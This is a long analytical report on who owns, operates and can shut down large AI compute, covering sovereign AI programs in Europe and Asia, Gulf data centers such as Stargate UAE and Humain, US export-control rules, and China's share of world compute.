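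Google's agreement also covers chips that SpaceX owns. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google could end the agreement if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by September 30, after a one-month grace period. Google Cloud said the deal would help it meet demand. If Google rents the capacity to its own customers, SpaceX may not know who is using it.

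Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic leaves the five labs' total compute unchanged. The Google deal reduces their share if the chips go to outside cloud customers, but not if DeepMind uses them. Together, Colossus 1 and the chips for Google amount to about 560,000 H100e, or 40% of SpaceX's fleet in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, which would still give SpaceX's own lab more compute than it had in 2025.

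These leases give SpaceX a say over how much compute its competitors get. In February, Musk accused Anthropic of hating Western civilization. In May, he said he had agreed to the lease after meeting the company's senior staff and finding that "no one set off my evil detector." He offered capacity to other AI companies that make similar efforts to benefit humanity. Unlike the commercial priorities CoreWeave described, this condition concerns what a customer might do with the chips, but Musk decides whether a company meets it.

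## Who controls the chips bought for national AI programs?

Companies own most of the chips bought for national AI programs, though governments own some. These programs may have provided a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue in mid-2026, so they are a large part of the recent growth in sales outside the hyperscalers. But nearly all of them depend on American technology. American companies also operate some of the sites, which gives the US government a legal claim over hardware in other countries.

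### What "sovereign AI" means

"Sovereign AI" has no agreed definition, so the measured size of these programs depends on which definition is used. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia uses the term for computing investments that governments outside the United States support or facilitate to further their national interests. That could include a regional cloud company that gets land and a grid connection from its government but pays for its chips with private money.

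*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a stricter definition. It requires government backing, an explicit link to national strategy and substantial public investment. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to govern important AI systems under its own law and keep enough control over the data, compute, models and safety measures, which a country could lack even after buying thousands of chips.

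By June 2026, CNAS had identified 185 projects, 59% of which involved infrastructure such as data centers and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Other countries rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars. If a government spent $300 million on chips and nothing on buildings or networking, it could buy about 8,000 B200s at the early 2025 price, or 0.1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

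### How much compute the programs have

Investment totals don't reliably indicate how many chips are running. CNAS warns that its figures combine government plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the original documents often don't distinguish between them. The totals therefore can't show how far announcements exceed deliveries.

Even a firm budget may be a poor guide to how many chips a program has. CNAS lists $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At $37,000 each, 4,000 chips would cost about $150 million, or 4% of the budget. Most of the money must be for something else, or for chips that haven't arrived.

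Nvidia's sales are a better guide because Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware. If sovereign projects made up 15% of its data center revenue in 2025, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests, they brought in about $29 billion. According to Deloitte, Nvidia had predicted $20 billion for the year, well below that figure.

Nvidia said in August 2026 that its sovereign business had more than tripled in a year and had grown 35% in a single quarter. It didn't give a dollar figure, but the 2025 share allows a rough estimate. If 15% also held for the July 2025 quarter, when data center revenue was $41.1 billion, sovereign revenue a year later was at least:

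3 × 15% × $41.1 billion ≈ $18.5 billion

Sovereign revenue was an estimated 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the July 2026 quarter. The estimate falls to 14% if the sovereign share in July 2025 was only 10% because more of that year's sales came later. PYMNTS reported that sovereign revenue more than tripled again in the year to October, so the July quarter wasn't an outlier.

On these estimates, sovereign projects accounted for a third to a half of the growth in Nvidia's non-hyperscale (ACIE) revenue in the year to July 2026. Much of the apparent spread of ownership in 2026 therefore depends on government support, even where private companies hold the chips.

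Converting sales into computing power takes more assumptions. This estimate assumes that Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the 13 million H100e the world added in 2025 and will supply the same share of an assumed 30 million in 2026. If sovereign projects received 15% of Nvidia's compute in 2025 and receive 14% to 20% in 2026, they would have received 4 million to 5 million H100e by the end of 2026, or 8% to 11% of a world stock of 50 million.

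This range includes the Gulf and chips that owners have received but not yet switched on. It may also be a little high, since smaller buyers tend to pay more per chip than hyperscalers do. The total in operation outside the Gulf and China must be lower, perhaps much lower.

### Programs outside the Gulf and China

The table lists projects that CNAS, Nvidia and news reports describe. They range from public supercomputers to commercial clouds with government support. Dashes mark missing details.

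| Country | Project | Owner or backers | Operator | Chips | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and the EU | 1HealthAI, an EU "AI factory" | Spanish, Galician and EU public bodies | CESGA, a public computing center | – | In development |
| France | Adastra2 | GENCI, a public body | CINES, a public computing center | 112 AMD MI300A | Operating since 2024 |
| France | Large AI campus | Mistral, Bpifrance, MGX, Nvidia | – | – | Announced |
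| Germany | "Sovereign" AI cloud | Deutsche Telekom, with Nvidia | – | – | Announced |
| India | Yotta and Neysa clouds | Regional neoclouds | The same companies | – | – |
| Japan | Noetra's AI factory | Noetra, described by Nvidia as Japan's national AI company | – | – | Announced July 2026 |
| South Korea | Cluster for the A.X K1 model | SK Telecom | Presumably SK Telecom | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 | Used for training |

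The two projects with chip counts have about 1,650 H100e in total, less than 0.01% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Two projects are too few to represent all national programs, but they show how small a completed project can be. In August, Nvidia said organizations in Europe had "unveiled" 35 new supercomputers, not all of which were necessarily running.

The French campus shows that the word "sovereign" can reveal little about ownership. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* describes the campus's backers as a French AI developer, a French government bank, an Emirati state-owned investor and Nvidia. If they disagreed about a customer, their contract might matter more than the campus's location in France.

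South Korea's arrangement is different again. The government funds SK Telecom's model through a national program, but the company bought the chips itself. It used between 1,024 and 1,536 of them for about 73 days to train A.X K1, which has 33 billion parameters active at a time, on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and token:

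6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a tenth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A cluster of this size is enough for a national language model but far too small to compete with the frontier labs.

### A French supercomputer and an American-run cloud

The public machine in Montpellier and the government cloud in Abu Dhabi both count as sovereign AI, although very different organizations control them.

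| | Adastra2 | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | GENCI | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, according to CNAS |
| Operator | CINES | Oracle |
| Users | Academic and industry researchers | Government agencies and regulated industries |
| State where the chips are | France | United Arab Emirates |
| Operator's home state | France | United States |
| Approximate compute | 110 H100e | 10,000 H100e |

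France holds all four layers of control over Adastra2. Researchers apply for time through the national allocation system, so the authorities learn who wants to use the machine before any work starts. The authorities can reject an applicant, and CINES can stop a job. Two American companies supply the machine, AMD the chips and HPE the system, but neither runs it. They could make it harder to maintain by withholding parts or support, but that wouldn't give them day-to-day control over its users.

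Abu Dhabi's government can decide which agencies use the cloud and require their data to stay in the emirate. But Oracle runs the service, so it probably has the most direct way to close an account or stop a workload. CNAS also lists G42, an Emirati company, as the provider of the underlying infrastructure. CNAS calls the department the "government owner", but this may mean that it owns the program, not that it has legal title to the chips.

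The United States can order Oracle to suspend the service. The United Arab Emirates could then send officials to the building and try to keep the hardware running, but it would need people and software to replace Oracle's. The UAE site gives its government access to about 90 times as much compute as Adastra2, but with less certainty that it could keep using it in a dispute.

### Location, cloud provider and chipmaker

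*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how many countries have control at each of three levels: whether AI data centers are on their territory, whether domestic companies own those data centers, and whether domestic companies supply the chips. The study covers three American, three Chinese and three European public cloud providers, which together had about 70% of the global market.

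The researchers counted cloud regions, which are groups of large, connected data centers that customers can choose to use. The providers had 225 regions, and 132 of them offered AI accelerators. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training and nine had chips suited only to inference. (Other accounts of the research give 32 or 34 countries.) The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China had 22 and the European Union had 27.

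The EU had slightly more AI regions than the United States, but The Decoder reports that American companies ran 87 regions worldwide, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six. So at least 61 of the American-run regions must have been outside the United States, and foreign companies must have run at least 21 of the EU's 27.

Even fewer countries passed the third test, which was whether they hosted accelerators from domestic suppliers. Only the United States and China did, according to Sherwood News. A European cloud company can run its data center without an American cloud company, but it will probably still need American chips.

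These figures measure how widely cloud services are available, not how much compute each country has. A cloud region with a few hundred GPUs counts the same as one with 100,000. A count of regions therefore can't establish that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute, which is what Deloitte says the research found.

The census also leaves out the small local clouds that many governments now support, and public supercomputers such as Adastra2, which aren't commercial cloud regions. The census is better evidence of why governments started these programs than of whether they have worked.

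Hawkins and her colleagues don't treat the third level as the right goal for every country. Bringing in a foreign cloud company can make supply more secure, but it also uses local power, water and land. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, adds that countries behind the technological frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about controlling every part of it. An American-run data center may be a reasonable choice for them.

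### Dependence on American technology

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of the projects therefore have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

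The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. That could mean more domestic control, but a list of partners can omit the most important supplier. For example, CNAS lists only South Korean partners for A.X K1, including the chip company Rebellions, although SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips.

Nvidia's software makes dependence on its chips harder to end. Developers write programs for those chips using CUDA, and would have to adapt and test the programs before moving to another vendor's hardware. Switching from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would be costly, according to CIO Dive's summary of Stanford HAI's study of commercial sovereignty products. The study also found that OpenAI's offering could give a country more access to frontier models without giving it more control over the systems that run them.

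The Economist concludes that sovereign AI will do little to reduce dependence on America and may waste a great deal of money. That seems right about chips, but it's too broad to apply to operations. A government that moves its work from Microsoft's cloud to a domestic operator still needs Nvidia for its next upgrade, but it no longer needs Microsoft's permission to run its workloads. Losing an operator could hurt the government the same day, while the harm from losing a chip supplier would come over months or years.

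### How far US law reaches

US law can apply to American operators abroad. Under the best-known example, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, US law enforcement can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) points out that a cloud's physical location may therefore matter less to customers than they expect.

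In June 2025, Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it couldn't guarantee that data Microsoft stored in France would be safe from US authorities. *Sovereign Compute*, a newsletter essay by ciphertalk, notes that this included data in a service sold in France as sovereign.

The CLOUD Act, however, covers access to data and doesn't give the US government a general power to switch off a foreign data center. The government would need another authority for that, such as sanctions or export controls, and the operator would have to comply.

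Axon Partners Group's *The Sovereignty Paradox* reports that a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its Fable and Mythos models for users worldwide. Axon is an investment firm promoting its own paper on sovereignty, so the account needs better confirmation. If it is accurate, a government with its own data center could still lose an American model it relied on, unless it had a copy it could run itself.

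Europeans worry about American companies cutting them off as well as about surveillance. According to Lawfare, earlier "sovereign cloud" products promised to keep stored data in a particular region and limit what the provider could see. Some also promised that staff based there would process the data, but the staff didn't have to be citizens of the region. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have offered significantly different versions since the second Trump administration took office. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in its European version, according to a company announcement cited in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

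The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the act aims to keep non-EU providers from operating the clouds that handle sensitive work. This targets the operator, the party US law can most clearly reach.

The potential reach of US law is wide. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 56% of the AI-related data center projects in their dataset, weighted by investment. Domestic companies operated 19%, and they couldn't identify an operator for the remaining 25%. American companies therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the investment in projects with a known operator.

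Those data stop in 2024, before most of the recent growth in sovereign projects. If Nvidia's sovereign sales now go mainly through regional neoclouds, the American operators' share may have fallen. The US government would then have to rely less on orders to the company running the machines and more on its influence over chip suppliers, which is strongest before the chips leave the suppliers' control.

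### Accountable public holders or weak supervisors?

National programs could make compute easier to control by adding public bodies that answer to a government. A university or national computing center can ask applicants how they plan to use its machines before granting access. It doesn't need every customer's payments to cover a loan, so it should lose less than a neocloud would by refusing someone.

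Public compute can also give a government leverage over private providers. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country needs to control some computing capacity for its AI rules to be credible. Otherwise the company that controls the compute can ignore the rules when they matter most. A government with backup capacity can threaten to suspend a cloud provider because the suspension wouldn't shut down every service that depends on that provider.

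A small holder may have legal authority but lack the operational control that *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* emphasizes. Detecting a stolen account or a suspicious training run takes logs, monitoring software and people who can interpret them.

The University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative has a reported infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million and aims to serve about 100 users in its first year and 300 users at five or more institutions by its third. The university could probably identify each user, but it is much less likely to have a security team that can examine what they are all running.

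How much poor monitoring matters depends on the number of chips. At the speed assumed for GPT-4's training, Adastra2's 112 chips would need about 19 years to train that model, so poor monitoring there wouldn't let someone secretly build a frontier system from scratch. The Abu Dhabi cloud could train it in about three months. But a small machine can still run a dangerous model that someone else trained, and could be harder for outsiders to notice.

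Regional neoclouds are a more serious concern than university machines because they will hold far more chips. Nvidia says it is working with such companies in Armenia, India, Malaysia, Australia, Taiwan and several African countries, among others. It guarantees payment for part of some neoclouds' capacity so that they don't have to commit an entire site to one large tenant. This gives smaller customers a better chance of getting compute, but a new operator may then have to check dozens of users instead of one.

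Governments have leverage over these companies. Kress said in August that a country can give land and power directly to a regional cloud company "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler." In return, it could require the company to keep customer records, report unusually large workloads and maintain a way to stop them. Without such conditions, the government has helped create another holder of compute but may know little about how customers use that compute.

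Public ownership creates a different problem when the government itself uses the chips. If a ministry owns the chips, a public agency runs them and the military uses them, no outside company can refuse service, as a foreign operator sometimes can. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* cites a case in which Microsoft ended an Israeli military unit's access to a cloud service. A government might see that as a reason to buy its own chips, while people worried about how the government would use them might prefer that it keep renting.

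## Who controls the large AI data centers being built in the Gulf?

Companies backed by Gulf governments lead the region's two largest AI data center programs, and American companies supply the chips. The programs differ most in who runs the machines. OpenAI and Oracle are due to run the main cluster in Abu Dhabi, while in Saudi Arabia the state-owned company Humain runs its own cloud and is looking for foreign tenants. Very little of the capacity either country has announced is operating yet.

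### What exists so far

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is the largest project. Its backers announced it in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, as a 26-square-kilometer site with up to 5 GW of data centers. G42 leads the project. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* describes G42 as an AI firm controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president.

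The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster expected to cost $30 billion. The partners announced that G42 would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

The first 200 MW is well advanced. In February 2026 the contractor reported that the structures were up, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate* (2026). By August, two 100 MW buildings had walls and roofs, and workers were installing equipment inside, according to Greg Jasmin, an executive at Khazna, the G42 company developing the site. He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, Khaleej Times reported in *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, however, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said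 it was still unclear how far the work had progressed.

Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) said in June that 500 MW would come online by the end of the year. That is more than two 100 MW buildings can supply, and most other accounts give 200 MW.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in 2025 and owns it. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported in September that Humain had opened a cloud service on Nvidia B300s and was also serving customers on AMD chips, but gave no numbers for either. The larger Saudi projects are at an earlier stage, as the table shows.

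| Project | Power | Chips | Owner | Operator | Intended users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first part | 200 MW | Nvidia, number unknown | G42 group (site); chips unknown | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI, UAE agencies and businesses | Under construction, due by end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, remainder | 800 MW | – | As above | As above | As above | No firm date |
| Rest of Abu Dhabi campus | Up to 4 GW | – | – | – | – | On paper |
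| Humain Cloud expansion | 14 MW | About 6,000 B300s | Humain | Humain | Humain's cloud customers | Due to start in late 2026 |
| Humain's Vera Rubin order | 70 MW | About 21,000 | Presumably Humain | Presumably Humain | Unnamed US client (50 MW), others | From mid-2027 |
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 100 MW | Nvidia, for Nebius's part | DataVolt (site) | DataVolt (site) | Nebius (up to 50 MW) | Under construction, due from late 2027 |
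| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW | – | Presumably Humain | – | – | Out to tender |

Humain's targets go far beyond these projects. It wants 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), then 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 84 MW in its Nvidia program is 5% of the 2027 target. Work on the first 100 MW of the planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon began only around the start of September, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The Riyadh site still had no builder in October. Unless Humain has several large sites it hasn't described, it will miss the 2027 target by a wide margin.

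Money is one reason. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the construction contract for the 100 MW site at about $1 billion. At that price, the buildings for 1.7 GW would cost $17 billion, excluding chips. Humain wants to rely less on its owner's money and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data center fund, so it needs tenants whose payments can support loans. Its agreement with Nebius is a first step but is still preliminary.

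Abu Dhabi has more money but a bigger electricity problem. At full load, the 5 GW campus would use a quarter as much power as the whole country consumed in 2025. The state is building a solar and battery project that will supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centers. Even if all of that power went to the campus, it would cover less than half of the planned 5 GW.

### What Washington has allowed

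Nearly all of these projects need American chips, so they need the US government's permission. At first, the Commerce Department granted this company by company. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 in September. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's speed, so the two batches total about 26,000 H100e.

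Later that month, the department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. If the chips were B300s, each allowance would equal about 88,000 H100e and draw about 79 MW, or 40% of what the first part of Stargate UAE can supply. Using all of that power would require a larger allowance for G42 or chips from someone else.

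Reuters reports that, in return for access, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), published on Mondaq by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the investments as "matching", which suggests that the UAE must invest more in the United States as it spends more on AI at home. The first chips under the partnership had reached the UAE by May 2026.

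In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced separate licenses with a list of approved buyers. Under the rule, which appears in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027
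- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The rule requires the recipient of the chips and all of their end users to be on the list, but it sets no limit on the number of chips. Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Department has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The department considers US security interests and the applicant's record of following export rules.

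The list includes the world's five largest owners of AI compute but not CoreWeave, Nebius or the other big neoclouds. Neoclouds can apply, but for now the easiest way to add compute in the UAE is through G42, the government, or a company that already has a lot of it.

The rule covers G42 and Core42 only temporarily. They have until April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" or apply again, and the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company involves. If G42 only had to register an American parent company, Sheikh Tahnoun could presumably still control it. But the US government would gain legal authority over the owner of the Abu Dhabi site, as it already has over OpenAI and Oracle.

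The department's reasons for the change were partly military. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran, and the rule includes praise for the country's help in the US-Israeli campaign that began in February. Access that a government grants to reward an ally could end if the two countries fell out.

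Saudi Arabia has no such list. It belongs to export-control group D:4, and a new rule restored license requirements for that group in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Humain may soon need a bigger allowance. The 6,000 B300s it plans to install first would leave room for 29,000 more Blackwells under the 2025 authorization. Its 21,000 Vera Rubin chips would exceed that remaining allowance if each counted as more than about 1.4 Blackwells, which is likely, although the chips for its American client might have a separate license.

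### The Gulf's share of the world's compute

The AI clusters in the Gulf whose size is public hold a tiny share of the world's AI compute. The Abu Dhabi government's cloud has about 10,000 H100e, and Microsoft's earlier licenses covered about 7,000. Even if Microsoft has also installed everything in its second batch and Humain gets its 6,000 B300s running by the end of 2026, the total would be only about 51,000 H100e, or 0.1% of a world stock of 50 million. Chips that other clouds run in the region would raise this figure.

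Stargate UAE would change the total more than anything else. If G42 and its partners filled the first 200 MW with B300s, at about 2,260 watts each, it would hold:

(200 MW ÷ 2,260 watts) × 2.5 ≈ 220,000 H100e

That is 0.4% of the world's stock. The share is lower if the 200 MW includes power for cooling. The assumption about the chips seems sound, since Humain plans 14 MW for 6,000 B300s, or about 2,330 watts each.

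At the same rate, a gigawatt powers about 1.1 million H100e. The full Abu Dhabi campus would hold 5.5 million and Humain's 3 GW would hold 3.3 million, together about 5% of the 170 million H100e that the world could have by the end of 2028. Newer chips will do more work per watt, and if they did twice as much, the share would be about 10%. But neither program is likely to be complete by 2028, and the world's stock will keep growing after that. The Abu Dhabi campus's 5 GW is only a little more than the 4.6 GW that CoreWeave alone has under contract.

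These data centers may not all reduce the share of AI compute held by the five largest owners. The chips for Stargate UAE would add to that share if Oracle buys them and reduce it if G42 does, although the same companies would run and use the machines either way.

### Who could stop a workload at Stargate UAE?

Suppose Stargate UAE's first 200 MW is running and someone is using a stolen account there for cyberattacks. Several parties could stop the attacks, some much more precisely than others.

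OpenAI, the main tenant, could act first. If the attacker is using one of OpenAI's models through its normal service, OpenAI can close the account within minutes without affecting other customers. It could also end one of its own training runs. A UAE ministry that buys access to the model can stop sending its own requests but can't stop anyone else from using the model.

The operators, Oracle and OpenAI, control the machines themselves. Oracle should be able to cut off a user's access or shut down particular servers. OpenAI is also the main tenant, so only Oracle could refuse it service as an outside party. Oracle might need OpenAI's cooperation to do so, depending on how the two companies divide the work, which they haven't explained publicly.

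G42 and Khazna control the building, its cooling and its power supply. They could turn off a hall or the whole site, but they probably couldn't tell one customer's work from another's.

The UAE government can give orders to anyone on its territory. It could send officials to the site or tell the state-backed utilities to cut the electricity. It may not need a formal order, since the man who controls G42 is also the national security adviser. The site's owner and the host state are formally separate, but they would probably act together in a security crisis.

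The US government has the least direct access. With suitable legal authority, it could order Oracle and OpenAI to stop the work, and both companies would have strong reasons to obey. It could also remove a company from the list of approved buyers, but the installed chips would keep running, so this would do little against an attack in progress.

The US and UAE governments are each better placed to stop the cluster than to keep it running against the other's wishes. If the US wanted it off, the UAE would have to replace Oracle's staff and software to keep it running, as it would at its government cloud. If the UAE wanted it off, it could cut the power, and the US could not restore it on site.

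This arrangement would not apply to chips that the UAE government buys for itself. The July rule lets ministries and the armed forces import chips without a license and without hiring an American operator. The government could then own, run and use the chips on its own soil, and the main remaining US control would be over the supply of new ones.

At Oxagon, DataVolt will own and operate the site, and Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands, will install its own Nvidia systems there, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The US government might therefore have no American company at the site that it could order to stop a workload, unless Nebius had an American customer.

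### Have the deals tied the Gulf to the United States?

Supporters of the deals say they keep the Gulf within an American system. *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, as saying in May, "The UAE is all in on American tech." He was promoting the partnership, but the projects do use American chips. Stargate UAE is using Nvidia's, and Humain buys from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, so switching to Chinese chips would be expensive for both.

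The deals have only partly put American companies in charge of operations. Abu Dhabi has given OpenAI and Oracle that role at its largest site. Saudi Arabia has accepted American chips but is trying to build its own operator, Humain, whose partners also include the French developer Mistral. If Humain could run large clusters by itself, it would need the United States mainly for future chips.

Critics' first objection is that chips or computing power will end up in China. The US government took this risk seriously for years. Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026) notes that US export rules, on paper, treated the UAE as a serious diversion risk even though it was a close security partner. The July rule still mentions smugglers who might exploit the country's role as a shipping hub, and says a US export control officer works there to help prevent smuggling.

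Chips are hard to smuggle out of a site like Stargate UAE. American staff would be running the cluster, and removing a meaningful number of chips would take whole racks offline. The risk is greater before the chips arrive, or at small sites that nobody visits.

Remote access is a more realistic route. A Chinese company can use chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, possibly through a subsidiary or reseller based elsewhere. A list of approved buyers offers limited protection because a cloud customer never receives the hardware. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for chips bound for any data center in the world that provides a lot of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also keeps the license requirement for the UAE, with an exception for approved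 buyers.

Compliance will depend on what operators know about their customers. Al Otaiba said the Abu Dhabi campus could serve about half of the world's population. As its services reach further, it will have more customers in countries where neither Oracle nor the UAE can easily check customers' identities.

### How much leverage do host governments have?

Another worry is that OpenAI and other American companies will come to depend on Gulf governments. So far, the buildings themselves give Abu Dhabi little leverage over OpenAI. The first 200 MW equals about a tenth of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and 3% to 4% of what outside forecasters expect it to have at the end of 2026. OpenAI could keep operating without the site, though losing it would be expensive.

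Abu Dhabi's money may matter more. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that Gulf funds were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was also an early investor in the American Stargate venture, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, its national oil company and its investment fund Mubadala. The emirate could soon be investing in OpenAI, buying its services and providing it with data center space.

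If a government agency in Abu Dhabi broke OpenAI's rules for using its models, closing the agency's account could put OpenAI's other relationships there at risk. CoreWeave has a similar problem with its largest tenants, but those tenants have no military and don't control the electricity supply.

There is no public evidence that Abu Dhabi has used this leverage, and it has a lot to lose. It has invested in American data centers, it needs more American chips, and G42's license-free access runs out in April 2027. The first 200 MW may have all its hardware by then, but most of the remaining 800 MW probably won't. For the next few years, Washington's ability to withhold chips will probably be a stronger threat than anything Abu Dhabi could do to OpenAI.

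### Data centers as targets

In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power at the two UAE sites. According to Reuters, the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Khazna said that all of its data centers in the UAE had kept running.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. In October, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard warned that AI facilities across the region could be targets if fighting resumed.

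These threats complicate the case for American operators. Having OpenAI and Oracle at the site makes it easier for Washington to see and stop what happens there, but Iran was aiming at sites with American links. A cluster run only by a Gulf company might be safer from Iran but harder for the United States to control.

The UAE has responded by redesigning the project. Reuters' sources said the first phase would go ahead with extra protection, while the rest of the 5 GW would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, air defenses, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

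Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from a single strike, but it would cost more because each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It would also make the compute less useful for training very large models.

Putting data halls inside mountains could also make the chips harder to monitor, since satellite images would show much less of them than of a 5 GW campus in the desert. The UAE and its American partners would still know where the halls were, but other governments and independent researchers would have to rely on what those partners chose to disclose.

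## How much AI compute does China hold, and who can command it?

Chinese companies held between 7% and 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide because nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled into China. Without smuggled chips, Epoch AI puts the share at just over 5% and finds that it has been falling. Beijing has legal authority over all hardware in China. The US government's power to stop a Chinese company's workload is mostly limited to chips the company rents abroad, and until November 2026 US rules appeared to allow those rentals.

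### What the 5% includes

Epoch AI's figure amounts to about 1.1 million H100e. Chinese companies have bought about 400,000 of these from Nvidia through official channels since 2022, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Huawei's Ascend chips make up most of the other 700,000, and AMD supplied the rest.

More than half of the official Nvidia compute came from the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025. Those chips provided 220,000 H100e at about $82,000 per H100e, more than five times the price of the same peak speed on a B200.

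The H100e measure understates the H20's value because it ignores memory. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model (inference) than for training one. The choice of measure also affects how important smuggling looks. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggled chips provided 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 but only 6% of the inference capacity.

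The 5% leaves out Cambricon, whose Siyuan chips compete with Huawei's, and China's smaller chipmakers. Adding them would raise the share a little.

### What Huawei can produce

Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, partly because Nvidia's official exports had paused. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* attributes much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) that TSMC had made in Taiwan. Huawei's past production is therefore a poor guide to what China can make without TSMC.

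SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, but also expected that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could replace it. Huawei would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month from SMIC, less than half of a conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* is more cautious, arguing that US controls on chipmaking equipment make very large-scale production more expensive for China. Both could be right, since SMIC might make enough dies for Huawei's current plans but struggle to match the millions of chips Nvidia sells.

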